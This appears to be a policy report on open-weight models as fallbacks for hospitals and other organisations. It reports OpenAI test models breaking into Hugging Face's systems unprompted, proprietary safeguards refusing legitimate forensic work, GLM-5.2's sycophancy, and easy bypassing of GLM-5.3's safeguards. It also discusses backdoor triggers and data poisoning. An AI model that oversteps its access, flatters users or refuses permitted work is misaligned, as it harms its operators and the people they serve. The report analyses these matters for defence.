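An ordinary trial can't rule out a backdoor. If a hospital checks 3,000 draft notes and finds no serious errors, it has learned a lot about how the model handles ordinary notes, but it still doesn't know what the model will do with a note that contains the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers, far too many to try.

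An opinion article in Just Security argues that the American government should set standards for trustworthy models, because backdoors, hijacking and political bias are all measurable. That is true of hijacking by known methods and largely true of bias. The claim is too optimistic about backdoors, because a test can find one but can't show that a model has none. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included no tests for planted backdoors, so its results are not evidence of whether the model has one.

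### Weak safeguards and political bias

Other flaws of open models are easier to measure. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious hacking purpose, but answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. Task wording may explain much of the difference between CAISI's and SaferAI's results, since GLM-5.2 also refused none of CAISI's attack-building tasks, which didn't state a malicious aim. In joint tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

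Weak refusals endanger the public more than they endanger a hospital whose own staff use the model. If patients can write to the model directly, weak refusals matter more, and the hospital needs its own filter, which a proprietary service would normally include. The Next Web mentions one candidate, Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

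Mowshowitz notes that GLM-5.2 did badly on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. This flaw could do more harm in hospitals, where a doctor who asks such a model to check a diagnosis may get agreement instead of a check.

Chinese models also avoid certain political subjects, and how much they do so depends on the language. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its censorship rate in Chinese was similar to that of a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably as training material.

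This bias hardly affects a clinical note or a repair to a program, but it could badly mislead a foreign ministry that uses the model to summarise Chinese news. An organisation should test a substitute in every language it works in, because a lack of bias in English is weak evidence of a lack of bias in Chinese. American proprietary models are unlikely to have the same bias, so comparing their answers with the substitute's should reveal it.

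### What holding the weights makes possible

Nobody can change a hospital's own copy of a model remotely unless they break into its servers, so test results remain valid as long as the software and settings stay the same. Staff can rerun old cases and try thousands of hostile inputs, and, unlike customers of a closed model, they can give researchers full access to the model's internal workings.

A backdoor works without remote access. Someone who knows the trigger can put it in a referral letter or an email that the model will read. A hospital's best protection is to limit the damage. If the model has no internet connection, it can't send patient records to a stranger, and if a doctor has to approve every prescription, it can't issue one by itself. These limits help whether or not a backdoor exists, and they are as useful against a hidden trait the model picked up through distillation.

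Old weights offer independence from newer models, because a model can't have learned from one that didn't exist yet. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, so K2.6 can't contain anything distilled from Fable 5.1. It could still have learned the same fault from an earlier Claude model, and it is weaker than newer open models. But storing the weights costs very little, and a hospital that discovered a fault in the autumn's models would at least have an earlier model to use.

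### Models with published training data

A few developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The best-known public-sector example is Apertus, from Switzerland. According to Mozilla, a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released all of it.

Published training data let outsiders look for the source of a fault. If a hospital found that a phrase made its model produce strange notes, researchers could search the training text for that phrase, remove the documents containing it and retrain the model if they had enough money. They could also check whether the text included another model's answers, so the hospital wouldn't have to rely on rumours about distillation.

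The experiments by Tang and colleagues show how useful this openness can be. The researchers used Pythia and OLMo models because they needed to know each model's starting weights and training data. They discovered that some published Pythia variants, which were supposed to have different starting weights, had the same ones, so they had to train replacements. Outsiders would have had little chance of catching such an error in a model like K3, whose training data and code are not public.

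Publishing a model's training data doesn't prove that the model is safe. It is hard to find 250 poisoned documents in a vast collection when nobody knows what they look like, and research on subliminal learning has shown that training data can be harmful even when it consists only of numbers. A fully open model also learns from much the same public web as other models, so it may well share their ordinary mistakes.

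The leading open-weight models are released without their data recipes, so an organisation that insists on having the recipe must use a less capable, fully open model. Such a model isn't capable enough for hard security work, but it may be for drafting notes or sorting enquiries, if it passes a trial on the hospital's own cases.

Most hospitals would do best to use a leading open-weight model as the main fallback, with tight limits on what it can do, and keep a fully open or older model in reserve for simple tasks. A court or an election office might reasonably choose the fully open model first, since the public has a stronger claim to know what data it was trained on.

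## Switching an organisation to another model

A hospital that has already tested an open model on its own cases could probably switch to it within a day, while one that starts preparing only after its supplier fails should expect to need several weeks. Downloading the model is quick. Most of the time goes on adjusting instructions, reconnecting other software and checking the results.

### From the decision to a working service

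The first step depends on why staff are switching models. If the old model has stopped working, they can leave its connections in place until it returns. If they no longer trust it, they should first revoke its passwords and access keys, because it could otherwise keep reading records and sending messages while they set up the replacement.

They then need the weights, preferably from a copy stored in advance, because a hurried search for a download is risky. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) reports on a fake copy of an OpenAI release with a description almost identical to the real one. The fake came with a small program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Staff should get the files and their digital fingerprints from the developer's own page, and shouldn't run any program that comes with the weights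 until someone has read its code.

Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection and needs a server with at least eight of the newest cards. If the server is ready, engineers who know the software might get a first answer from the model on the same day. Before the model can write notes the way the hospital wants, they also have to transfer the prompts, which are the standing instructions for each job.

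Next, the engineers connect the model to the records system, the search tool and anything else it needs. Each connection should have a new access key, and starting with read-only access is safest. The engineers then run the cases they saved from an earlier trial and compare the results with the old model's.

Staff also need to know which mistakes the new model tends to make, especially if the old one was so reliable that they had stopped checking its work closely. A one-hour briefing for the 1,400 people in the earlier hospital example would take 1,400 working hours, as much as two engineers work in four months. In an emergency, a single page of warnings is more realistic, provided the few people who do the riskiest work have been properly trained beforehand. The hospital can also move one job at a time, starting with the most urgent.

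### What changes in the results

Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced a proprietary model with an open one in a working product. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly by searching a client's documents for answers for call-centre staff. The system ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire.

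The team considered only models that had passed the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. It then rejected any that couldn't reliably write answers in XML, the structured format the rest of the product needed. This ruled out both of OpenAI's open models, including gpt-oss-120b, which is otherwise a good candidate for a hospital with a single card. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same problem, but a few examples in the prompt fixed it.

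Qwen3-32B became the main replacement. Its share of correct answers was about 10 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku's on the company's own questions (90% interval 4 to 16) and 6 points higher on a public test. It was also cheaper and faster. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models. The team tried three ways of rewriting it for another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but none was clearly better.

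Verint was replacing a small model from 2024 with a newer one, so the improvement is unsurprising. An organisation that lost a leading proprietary model would more likely get worse results. The case does show that a company can put an open model into a large existing service without rebuilding the service.

Casey and colleagues also dealt with a problem that any organisation will meet when it retests. People can grade only a few hundred answers, so another model usually grades the rest, and it makes mistakes. If c is the true share of correct answers, the grader will pass this share:

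share passed = T × c + F × (1 − c)

T is the chance that it passes a correct answer, and F the chance that it passes a wrong one. Verint measured both by having three people grade a sample of the answers. Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

c = (share passed − F) / (T − F)

The best grader had a T of 0.905 and an F of 0.375 on the company's own questions. Suppose it passed 80% of the old model's answers and 85% of the new one's. The true shares would be about 80% and 90%, so the real improvement would be almost twice the measured one. An off-the-shelf grader passed 76% of the correct answers and 69% of the wrong ones, which makes it nearly useless for comparing models. (Casey and colleagues used a fuller version of this method that also allows for uncertainty in T and F.)

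Verint's graders ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. A hospital with a grader like this would lose it too if it lost access to all Claude models, so it should have a second grader ready that doesn't run on Claude, and keep the answers that people have already graded.

Instructions that worked well on an older model can also fail on a more capable one. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of prompts for Tursio, a program that turns ordinary questions into database searches. The prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it left out steps the older model had inferred, such as sorting results by date when someone asked about a change "over time". New prompts with explicit rules and examples brought the pass rate back to 100%.

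A small drop can matter because one request may involve many calls to the model. Tursio makes an average of 33 calls per request. If one call in a thousand went wrong and any error spoiled the result, about 3% of requests would fail. The company's first migration took a couple of months and later ones a couple of weeks, which suggests that much of the early work was reusable. However, all these migrations were between OpenAI models, and switching to another developer's model could require more adjustment.

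### Moving an agent

An agent also depends on its harness, which organisations often adjust to suit one model. The evidence on whether those adjustments help another model is mixed. *VERSE* (2026) tested ten harnesses that software had improved for one small model, unchanged, on a different model. On average, almost all the benefit disappeared. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in typed commands, still helped, but workarounds for the first model's own habits did not.

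*Harness^2* (2026) found much better transfer. A harness refined for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the open model GLM-5 from 58.5 to 75.8 on coding tasks, although Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6 points. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, and GLM-5 again gained the most. These scores seem to rest on only 18 tasks, so the exact gains are uncertain. This evidence favours trying the old harness first and removing any instructions written only to handle the old model's quirks.

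Models can depend on a harness too. *DCAS* (2026) tested four open coding models of 30 to 32 billion parameters that had extra training on agent tasks. Each did worse in at least one harness it hadn't trained on. Training on a mixture of harnesses didn't fully solve the problem. One model trained this way scored 50.8% in Claude Code but 15.6% in a simpler harness called mini-swe-agent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), written by a newer open model's developers, reports that the model maintains its performance across harnesses, and attributes this to varied training data. An organisation should still test the exact combination of model and harness it plans to use.

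The organisation should also make sure it will still have the harness. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an Anthropic outage in September affected both the models and Claude Code, the company's harness for programmers. A team that has built all its work around a supplier's harness may have to replace the harness and the model together.

### How long teams take in practice

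Many software teams replace a model only after it has stopped working, even with months of warning. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of the shutdown, and only 27% within a month.

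These are open-source projects, and many are hobbies or programs that nobody was using at the time, so a hospital with a broken service would react faster. But only 8% of the projects that named their new model had moved to a different provider, so most were making an easier switch than a hospital that had lost its supplier would face.

The amount of work depended heavily on what the program did. Kim gives these medians:

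| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search through documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular job, take the most work to replace because that training doesn't carry over to a new base model. A hospital that has fine-tuned a proprietary model should keep the training examples so that it can fine-tune an open one.

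Some organisations route all their requests through a gateway, software that can pass them to any of several models. Kim found that a gateway made the change smaller than in most other complex applications, but 70% of the projects with a gateway or similar layer still changed late, about the same share as the rest. Experience didn't help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two model retirements, 73% of the changes came late, both the first time and in later rounds, though fixes in the later rounds arrived sooner.

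Longer notice seemed to help. When OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing one of its interfaces, only 13% of the changes came late. Some projects hid the failure from users. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable. A hospital's software should show an error when a model doesn't respond, so that staff know they need the fallback.

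### Running, idle or no standby

A running standby is always switched on, ideally with staff using it for some of their daily work. A prepared but idle standby consists of stored weights, tested settings and a contract for servers that start only when needed. The table compares the two for the hospital with 400 doctors. The recovery times are rough estimates, and the costs exclude the proprietary service.

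| | Running standby | Prepared but idle | No standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until essential work resumes | Minutes | Half a day to a day | Several weeks |
| Yearly cost before any failure | About $740,000 | About $120,000 | Nothing |
| Main weakness | Expensive for rare use | Servers may not be available | Little time to test or train |

The running standby is the two-server system priced earlier. The cost of the idle one assumes $100,000 for half an engineer's time and $18,400 for four three-day drills a year on 32 rented H100s. Guaranteed access to the machines would cost extra, but without it the idle standby could fail in the kind of shortage the hospital bought it for.

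The running standby costs about $620,000 more a year than the idle one and saves perhaps half a day per failure. If drafting notes with AI saves each doctor 16 to 30 minutes a shift, the estimate from emergency physicians in Alberta, the hospital loses 53 to 100 hours of doctors' time in half a day without it. That time is worth at most $15,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The supplier would have to fail more than 40 times a year for the running standby to pay for itself on notes alone. It could still be worth the money for work where a delay of half a day might injure someone.

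Outages seem to be getting more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, a company that tracks internet services. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, days with more than ten times a service's usual number of user complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. However, the usual number is the median for the whole period, so a fast-growing service would pass the threshold more easily towards the end even if it had not become less reliable.

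Many outages are also too short for an idle standby to help. Anthropic's outage on 3 September 2026 lasted just under three hours. A second proprietary supplier is a cheap way to cover most short outages, but Cornelißen reports that ChatGPT and Grok had problems at the same time. None of the companies had publicly explained the cause by the next day. A hospital that can't wait three hours could keep a smaller open model running on a single graphics card for urgent notes, and start the larger system only for longer outages.

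### Why open models reach daily use less often

Mozilla and SlashData's survey of May 2026 covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 51% of developers who use open models run them in production, meaning in a finished service, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap was only 5 points at the pilot stage, so many of the difficulties of keeping an open model in service probably appear after the first trials.

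The most common obstacles in Mozilla's results were infrastructure costs (27%); security, privacy or compliance (26%); maintenance (24%); complex deployment (23%); and a lack of specialised support (22%). Only 12% reported no major difficulties.

Large companies don't seem to find open models much easier to use than small ones do. Among professional developers, the share running closed models in production rises from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises, while the share running open models rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData concludes that individual organisations can't solve the problem just by spending more money. Another explanation is that large companies have less reason to put an open model into production, because they can afford closed services and prefer a supplier that will sign a detailed contract.

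The survey also doesn't measure how often an attempted switch fails, since some developers use open models only for experiments. An organisation in an emergency might accept a slow or awkward system that it would reject in normal times. But it would have to overcome the same obstacles in days instead of months, which is a good reason to deal with security approval and maintenance in advance.

### Hugging Face's investigation

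In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's production systems without human direction, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its models' role only after Hugging Face published its first account.

Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first sent the log to leading proprietary models through their commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because it contained real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model released about a month earlier, and ran it on the company's own servers. AI agents used the model to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from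 false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because GLM-5.2 ran locally, this analysis sent no attack data, passwords or keys to an outside company.

The case shows that an open model can take over a demanding job during an emergency, and that being a paying customer in good standing doesn't guarantee service. Hugging Face's chief executive says in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that defenders can't risk a tool refusing to examine evidence or a provider flagging their account during an attack. He has a commercial interest in open models, but the refusals are hard to explain away. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that a tested model counts as a fallback but an exception process does not.

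Most organisations could not have switched so easily. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it already had the servers and people who knew how to use them. It also needed the model for only one task. It didn't have to move thousands of staff to a new model, connect the model to patient records or keep it running for months.

The amount of data was also modest. If each event took 1,000 tokens, the whole log would be 17 million tokens. A single server that read 7,900 tokens a second, the rate the example hospital needs in its busiest hour, could read it once in about 36 minutes. The agents probably read parts of it many times, but the job still didn't need a large cluster.

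Hugging Face hasn't published an error rate for the analysis or a comparison with a proprietary model, so outsiders can't tell how much GLM-5.2 missed. The recovery relied only partly on the model's judgement. Lee reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because code left by the intruding models looked too much like real malicious software. Other organisations could likewise use an open model to find damage quickly, while assuming that it has missed some.

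### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

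The government allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of these organisations at over 100. According to the timeline in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again from 1 July.

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers had an easy substitute. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, but told users they could still choose Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5.

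There is no complete record of what customers used instead. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on requests sent through OpenRouter, found that Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last week of June. Z.ai's GLM models reached 6.7%. The post gives their starting share as zero, but its daily figures imply between 1% and 2%.

The post suggests that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. This is possible, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, only four days after the order, and a good, cheap new model would have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's weekly total also fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion. By the post's figures, it had been about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out, so customers were using Anthropic's older models more during the withdrawal than they had used all its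 models before the launch.

Few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Even a month after its launch, it accounted for only 6% of Anthropic tokens in billing data from the payments company Ramp, cited by the investor Tunguz. Opus 4.8 was the most popular Anthropic model by spending in July, with 28%, according to Ramp figures quoted by the programmer Willison. Banks were even less likely to depend on Fable 5. Unique AI, which sells AI software to financial firms, considered it unsuitable for them because Anthropic insisted on storing all prompts and answers for 30 days.

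Security teams were probably the worst affected, because older models were a poorer substitute for Mythos 5. A former White House official says in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. More than a hundred executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. The order didn't apply to open models, but none matched Mythos at the time.

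The withdrawal shows that a government can take a leading model away from every customer within hours. It provides little evidence about whether open models could replace a whole supplier, because customers lost two new models and kept the rest. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came closer to the loss of a whole supplier. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in March the Pentagon required the American military to stop using all of the company's models. Military users could not fall back on an older Claude model, but there seems to be no public account of how well they coped.

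When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, and some users reported that it had become harder to get answers to ordinary coding and biology questions. An organisation that switches back to a model after it returns should therefore rerun its tests, even if the model's name is the same.

### Rules that require an exit plan

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy in case they lose an outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. A language model that a bank rents over the internet for such a function would normally be covered, although the law doesn't mention language models specifically.

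Under Article 28, the strategy must allow for the supplier's failure and a decline in its service quality. The bank must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. It must also document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. An open model on the bank's own servers could meet these requirements, but so could a contract with a second proprietary supplier.

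DORA also requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves away. This would help if a supplier raised its prices or closed a product. It would not have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic had to cut off its customers the same evening, and it would not help if the bank no longer trusted the supplier's model. A bank's plan should therefore also cover switching with no notice and no help from the supplier.

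American hospitals have no close equivalent. Federal health-privacy rules require them to plan for emergencies, but mainly to keep patient data safe and recoverable. Hospitals largely decide for themselves whether to have a substitute for the AI that drafts their notes. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need to control access to AI by nationality. A future order might bar a hospital's foreign doctors from using a model that its American staff can still use.

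### Working without AI

If no model is available, people have to do the work themselves. Manual work has two advantages over any standby model. It can start immediately, and it doesn't share a hidden flaw with the system it replaces. It is also the safest stopgap when staff suspect a model has become untrustworthy but don't yet know what is wrong.

The time lost on clinical notes would be manageable. If each of the 400 doctors lost 16 to 30 minutes a shift, the hospital would lose 107 to 200 doctor-hours a day, equivalent to 13 to 25 eight-hour shifts. It could make up much of that by postponing routine appointments.

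Work is harder to hand back to people once they have stopped doing it. Suppose an AI model checks all 6,000 of a hospital's daily notes for missed allergies and wrong doses, and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check one. Checking them all by hand would take 200 hours a day, or 25 pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. If the hospital could spare only five, they would check 1,200 notes and leave 4,800 unchecked. They would need a rule for choosing which notes to check first, such as starting with those that contain new prescriptions for children or for patients who take many drugs.

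The hospital should write that rule in advance and practise it, perhaps by turning the AI off in one department for a day every few months. A drill would show whether staff can still find the forms, the drug reference and the telephone numbers they need. The hospital could also measure how many notes five pharmacists can check, and use that figure in a long failure to decide how many patients to book until a replacement model is working.

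## Whether new open-weight models will keep being released

A hospital can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer goes bankrupt or a government bans new releases. But the model falls further behind as proprietary ones improve, and the hospital can only narrow the gap if someone releases a better open-weight model. Such releases depend on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, that give their weights away for business reasons.

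### What a one-year halt would do

The lag counts the days since a proprietary model first matched the best open one. If releases stop, that first day stays where it is and the lag grows by a day every day. It was 93 days on 3 December 2026, by Raschka's count, so after a one-year halt it would be:

93 + 365 = 458 days

That is about 15 months. A halt in China alone would do much less damage, because American developers could take over, though they lag somewhat further behind the frontier. If that lag stayed at 177 days, their models would match Claude Fable 5.1, and therefore Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late February 2027.

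| From December 2026 | Lag a year later |
|---|---|
| Releases continue as before | Two to six months |
| Chinese releases stop, American ones continue | Six months or somewhat more |
| All releases stop | 15 months |
| All releases stop, for an organisation that can't use Chinese models | 18 months |

As open models fall further behind, the gap in ability grows faster than the lag in time. Mozilla estimates that the length of task proprietary models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, they could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as an open model 93 days behind could. After the halt, when the lag would be 15 months, the ratio would be 2^(15/5.5), or about 6.6. The wider gap would mainly hurt security teams whose attackers had newer models.

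### Why companies give weights away

Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to its own servers after other companies start hosting its model. Kyle Chan told Krywko that American chip controls make releasing the weights more attractive, because other companies' machines can serve the users that Moonshot can't. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that an admired release attracts investors and staff. Z.ai's shares, for example, rose more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June as GLM-5.2 drew attention, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

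Chipmakers have a different motive. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) points out that Nvidia gains when more organisations run models on its hardware, whoever made the models. Amazon also has its own chips.

These motives could all change. A developer with enough chips to serve everyone would gain less from letting rivals host its model, and one whose investors wanted profits might keep its best model for paying customers. OpenAI and Google already offer open models but reserve their most capable ones for their own services.

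The main supplier of open-weight models has changed before. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that the open models people talked about used to be almost always Meta's Llamas. In the year before February 2026, all of them came from China. Users kept getting new models because other companies stepped in, and that would have to happen again if the Chinese developers stopped releasing them.

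### Licences that demand a share of revenue

A developer can publish weights and still charge for some uses. GLM-5.2 came with an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material without paying. GLM-5.3 did not, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), although Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the same licence as GLM-5.2.

Amazon's Ergo has an acceptable-use policy and a revenue-sharing licence, which gives the developer part of what others earn from the model. In Lambert (2026), *Podcast #21*, Lambert's co-host Florian Brand says such licences are increasingly common. Lambert doesn't know whether they bring in enough money, which he considers crucial to whether the new American releases will last.

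If they do, hospitals may benefit even though hosting gets more expensive, because a developer with income from its open models has a reason to keep making them. But a hospital should check whether its own use requires payment and whether the developer can end the licence. The model would still run after the licence ended, but the hospital might no longer have the right to use it. The hospital should also store a copy of the licence with the weights.

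### American developers return

On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open model of about a trillion parameters that scored between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index. The release was a surprise because Amazon had shut its laboratory for advanced AI in July and, Brand says, everyone thought it was done developing its own models. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model under their own control and worried about depending on China.

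Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first model, Beam, in October. Thinking Machines, another start-up, followed with Inkling 2 Small in November, and Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super on the same day as Ergo. A complete halt is less likely now that four American developers have released models within two months, but none has yet matched the best Chinese model.

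### Lambert's forecasts

Lambert expects money to decide how long this continues. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that plenty of people and governments want open models, but that supply depends entirely on which business strategies can support them. His main forecasts are:

- Chinese developers will run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026. The effect on their models will show three to nine months later.
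- American open models will slowly regain users from early 2027.
- Alarm over powerful proprietary models will lead to repeated calls for bans on open ones, and perhaps to burdensome rules.
- New ways of funding open models will emerge as organisations realise that they can't rely on a single company for AI.

It is too early to judge the first forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at its release in November, but if funding became tight this winter, the effect might not show until the summer or autumn of 2027. Z.ai's share price suggests that investors were still willing to invest in open models in June. The American releases this autumn fit the second forecast, although he predicted use, not releases.

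Chinese developers also face new obstacles. American rules from November restrict their remote access to advanced American chips, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic says its new defences against distillation have cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning text that outsiders can extract, according to Zhou. Lambert thinks changes in distillation won't decide the balance between open and closed models. If he is wrong, the lag should start to grow in 2027.

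### The American debate over Chinese models

In June 2026, a panel of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, officials considered procurement limits and security warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning the models (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions against developers that had copied American models.

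Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed restrictions. Suhail Doshi, who founded an association of small technology companies, said a ban would kill hundreds of firms at once, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*.

The summer ended without a ban. On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies a voluntary testing framework that excluded American open-weight models, though officials might review those models later if their abilities increased sharply (Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026)). By 20 November, the government still had not restricted or punished Chinese developers. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials were discussing a rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

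Congress may go further for government work. Zhou describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon prohibit models from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, as well as models substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. The FIREWALL Act would prevent a federal veterans' hospital from using Kimi, though a private hospital could still use it under either proposal. Software suppliers with federal customers might drop Chinese models to avoid maintaining two versions.

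### Chinese limits on release

Webster is certain that Beijing could directly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and he infers that it found the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged openness but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks officials haven't decided how to balance these goals. He doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, since the state already monitors the internet closely, but he thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might prompt one.

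In June and July, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a simple filing requirement for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on publishing or exporting the most sensitive models.

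The draft rules that followed on 16 October are milder. They cover 23 AI technologies. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce requires companies to register exports of these technologies while the government prepares the final version. Technology that is already public is exempt. The ministry's spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that companies publishing AI technology as open source would get licences automatically, more or less as soon as they file.

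*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open releases by 22 October. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the new duty hasn't stopped releases of leading models. But the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict technology for finding security flaws with AI. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find such flaws. Depending on the final wording, the government could use these categories to hold back a successor.

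### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but did not release the weights until 28 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held them back because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

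The delay did little to improve the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers could still get round them at least 64% of the time with simple techniques. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

A delay can still give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations in April, and Fasano and colleagues say those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They consider GLM-5.3, an open model, similarly capable, so defenders had about four months' head start, compared with the two weeks that Z.ai gave its partners. Holding every release back for two weeks would barely affect a fallback, but a six-month delay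 would roughly triple the lag.

### The case for restriction

Nobody can switch off another user's copy of an open model, which makes the model a dependable fallback for a hospital but also useful to criminals such as ransomware gangs. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, whereas the developer of a proprietary model can repair its safeguards and close an attacker's account.

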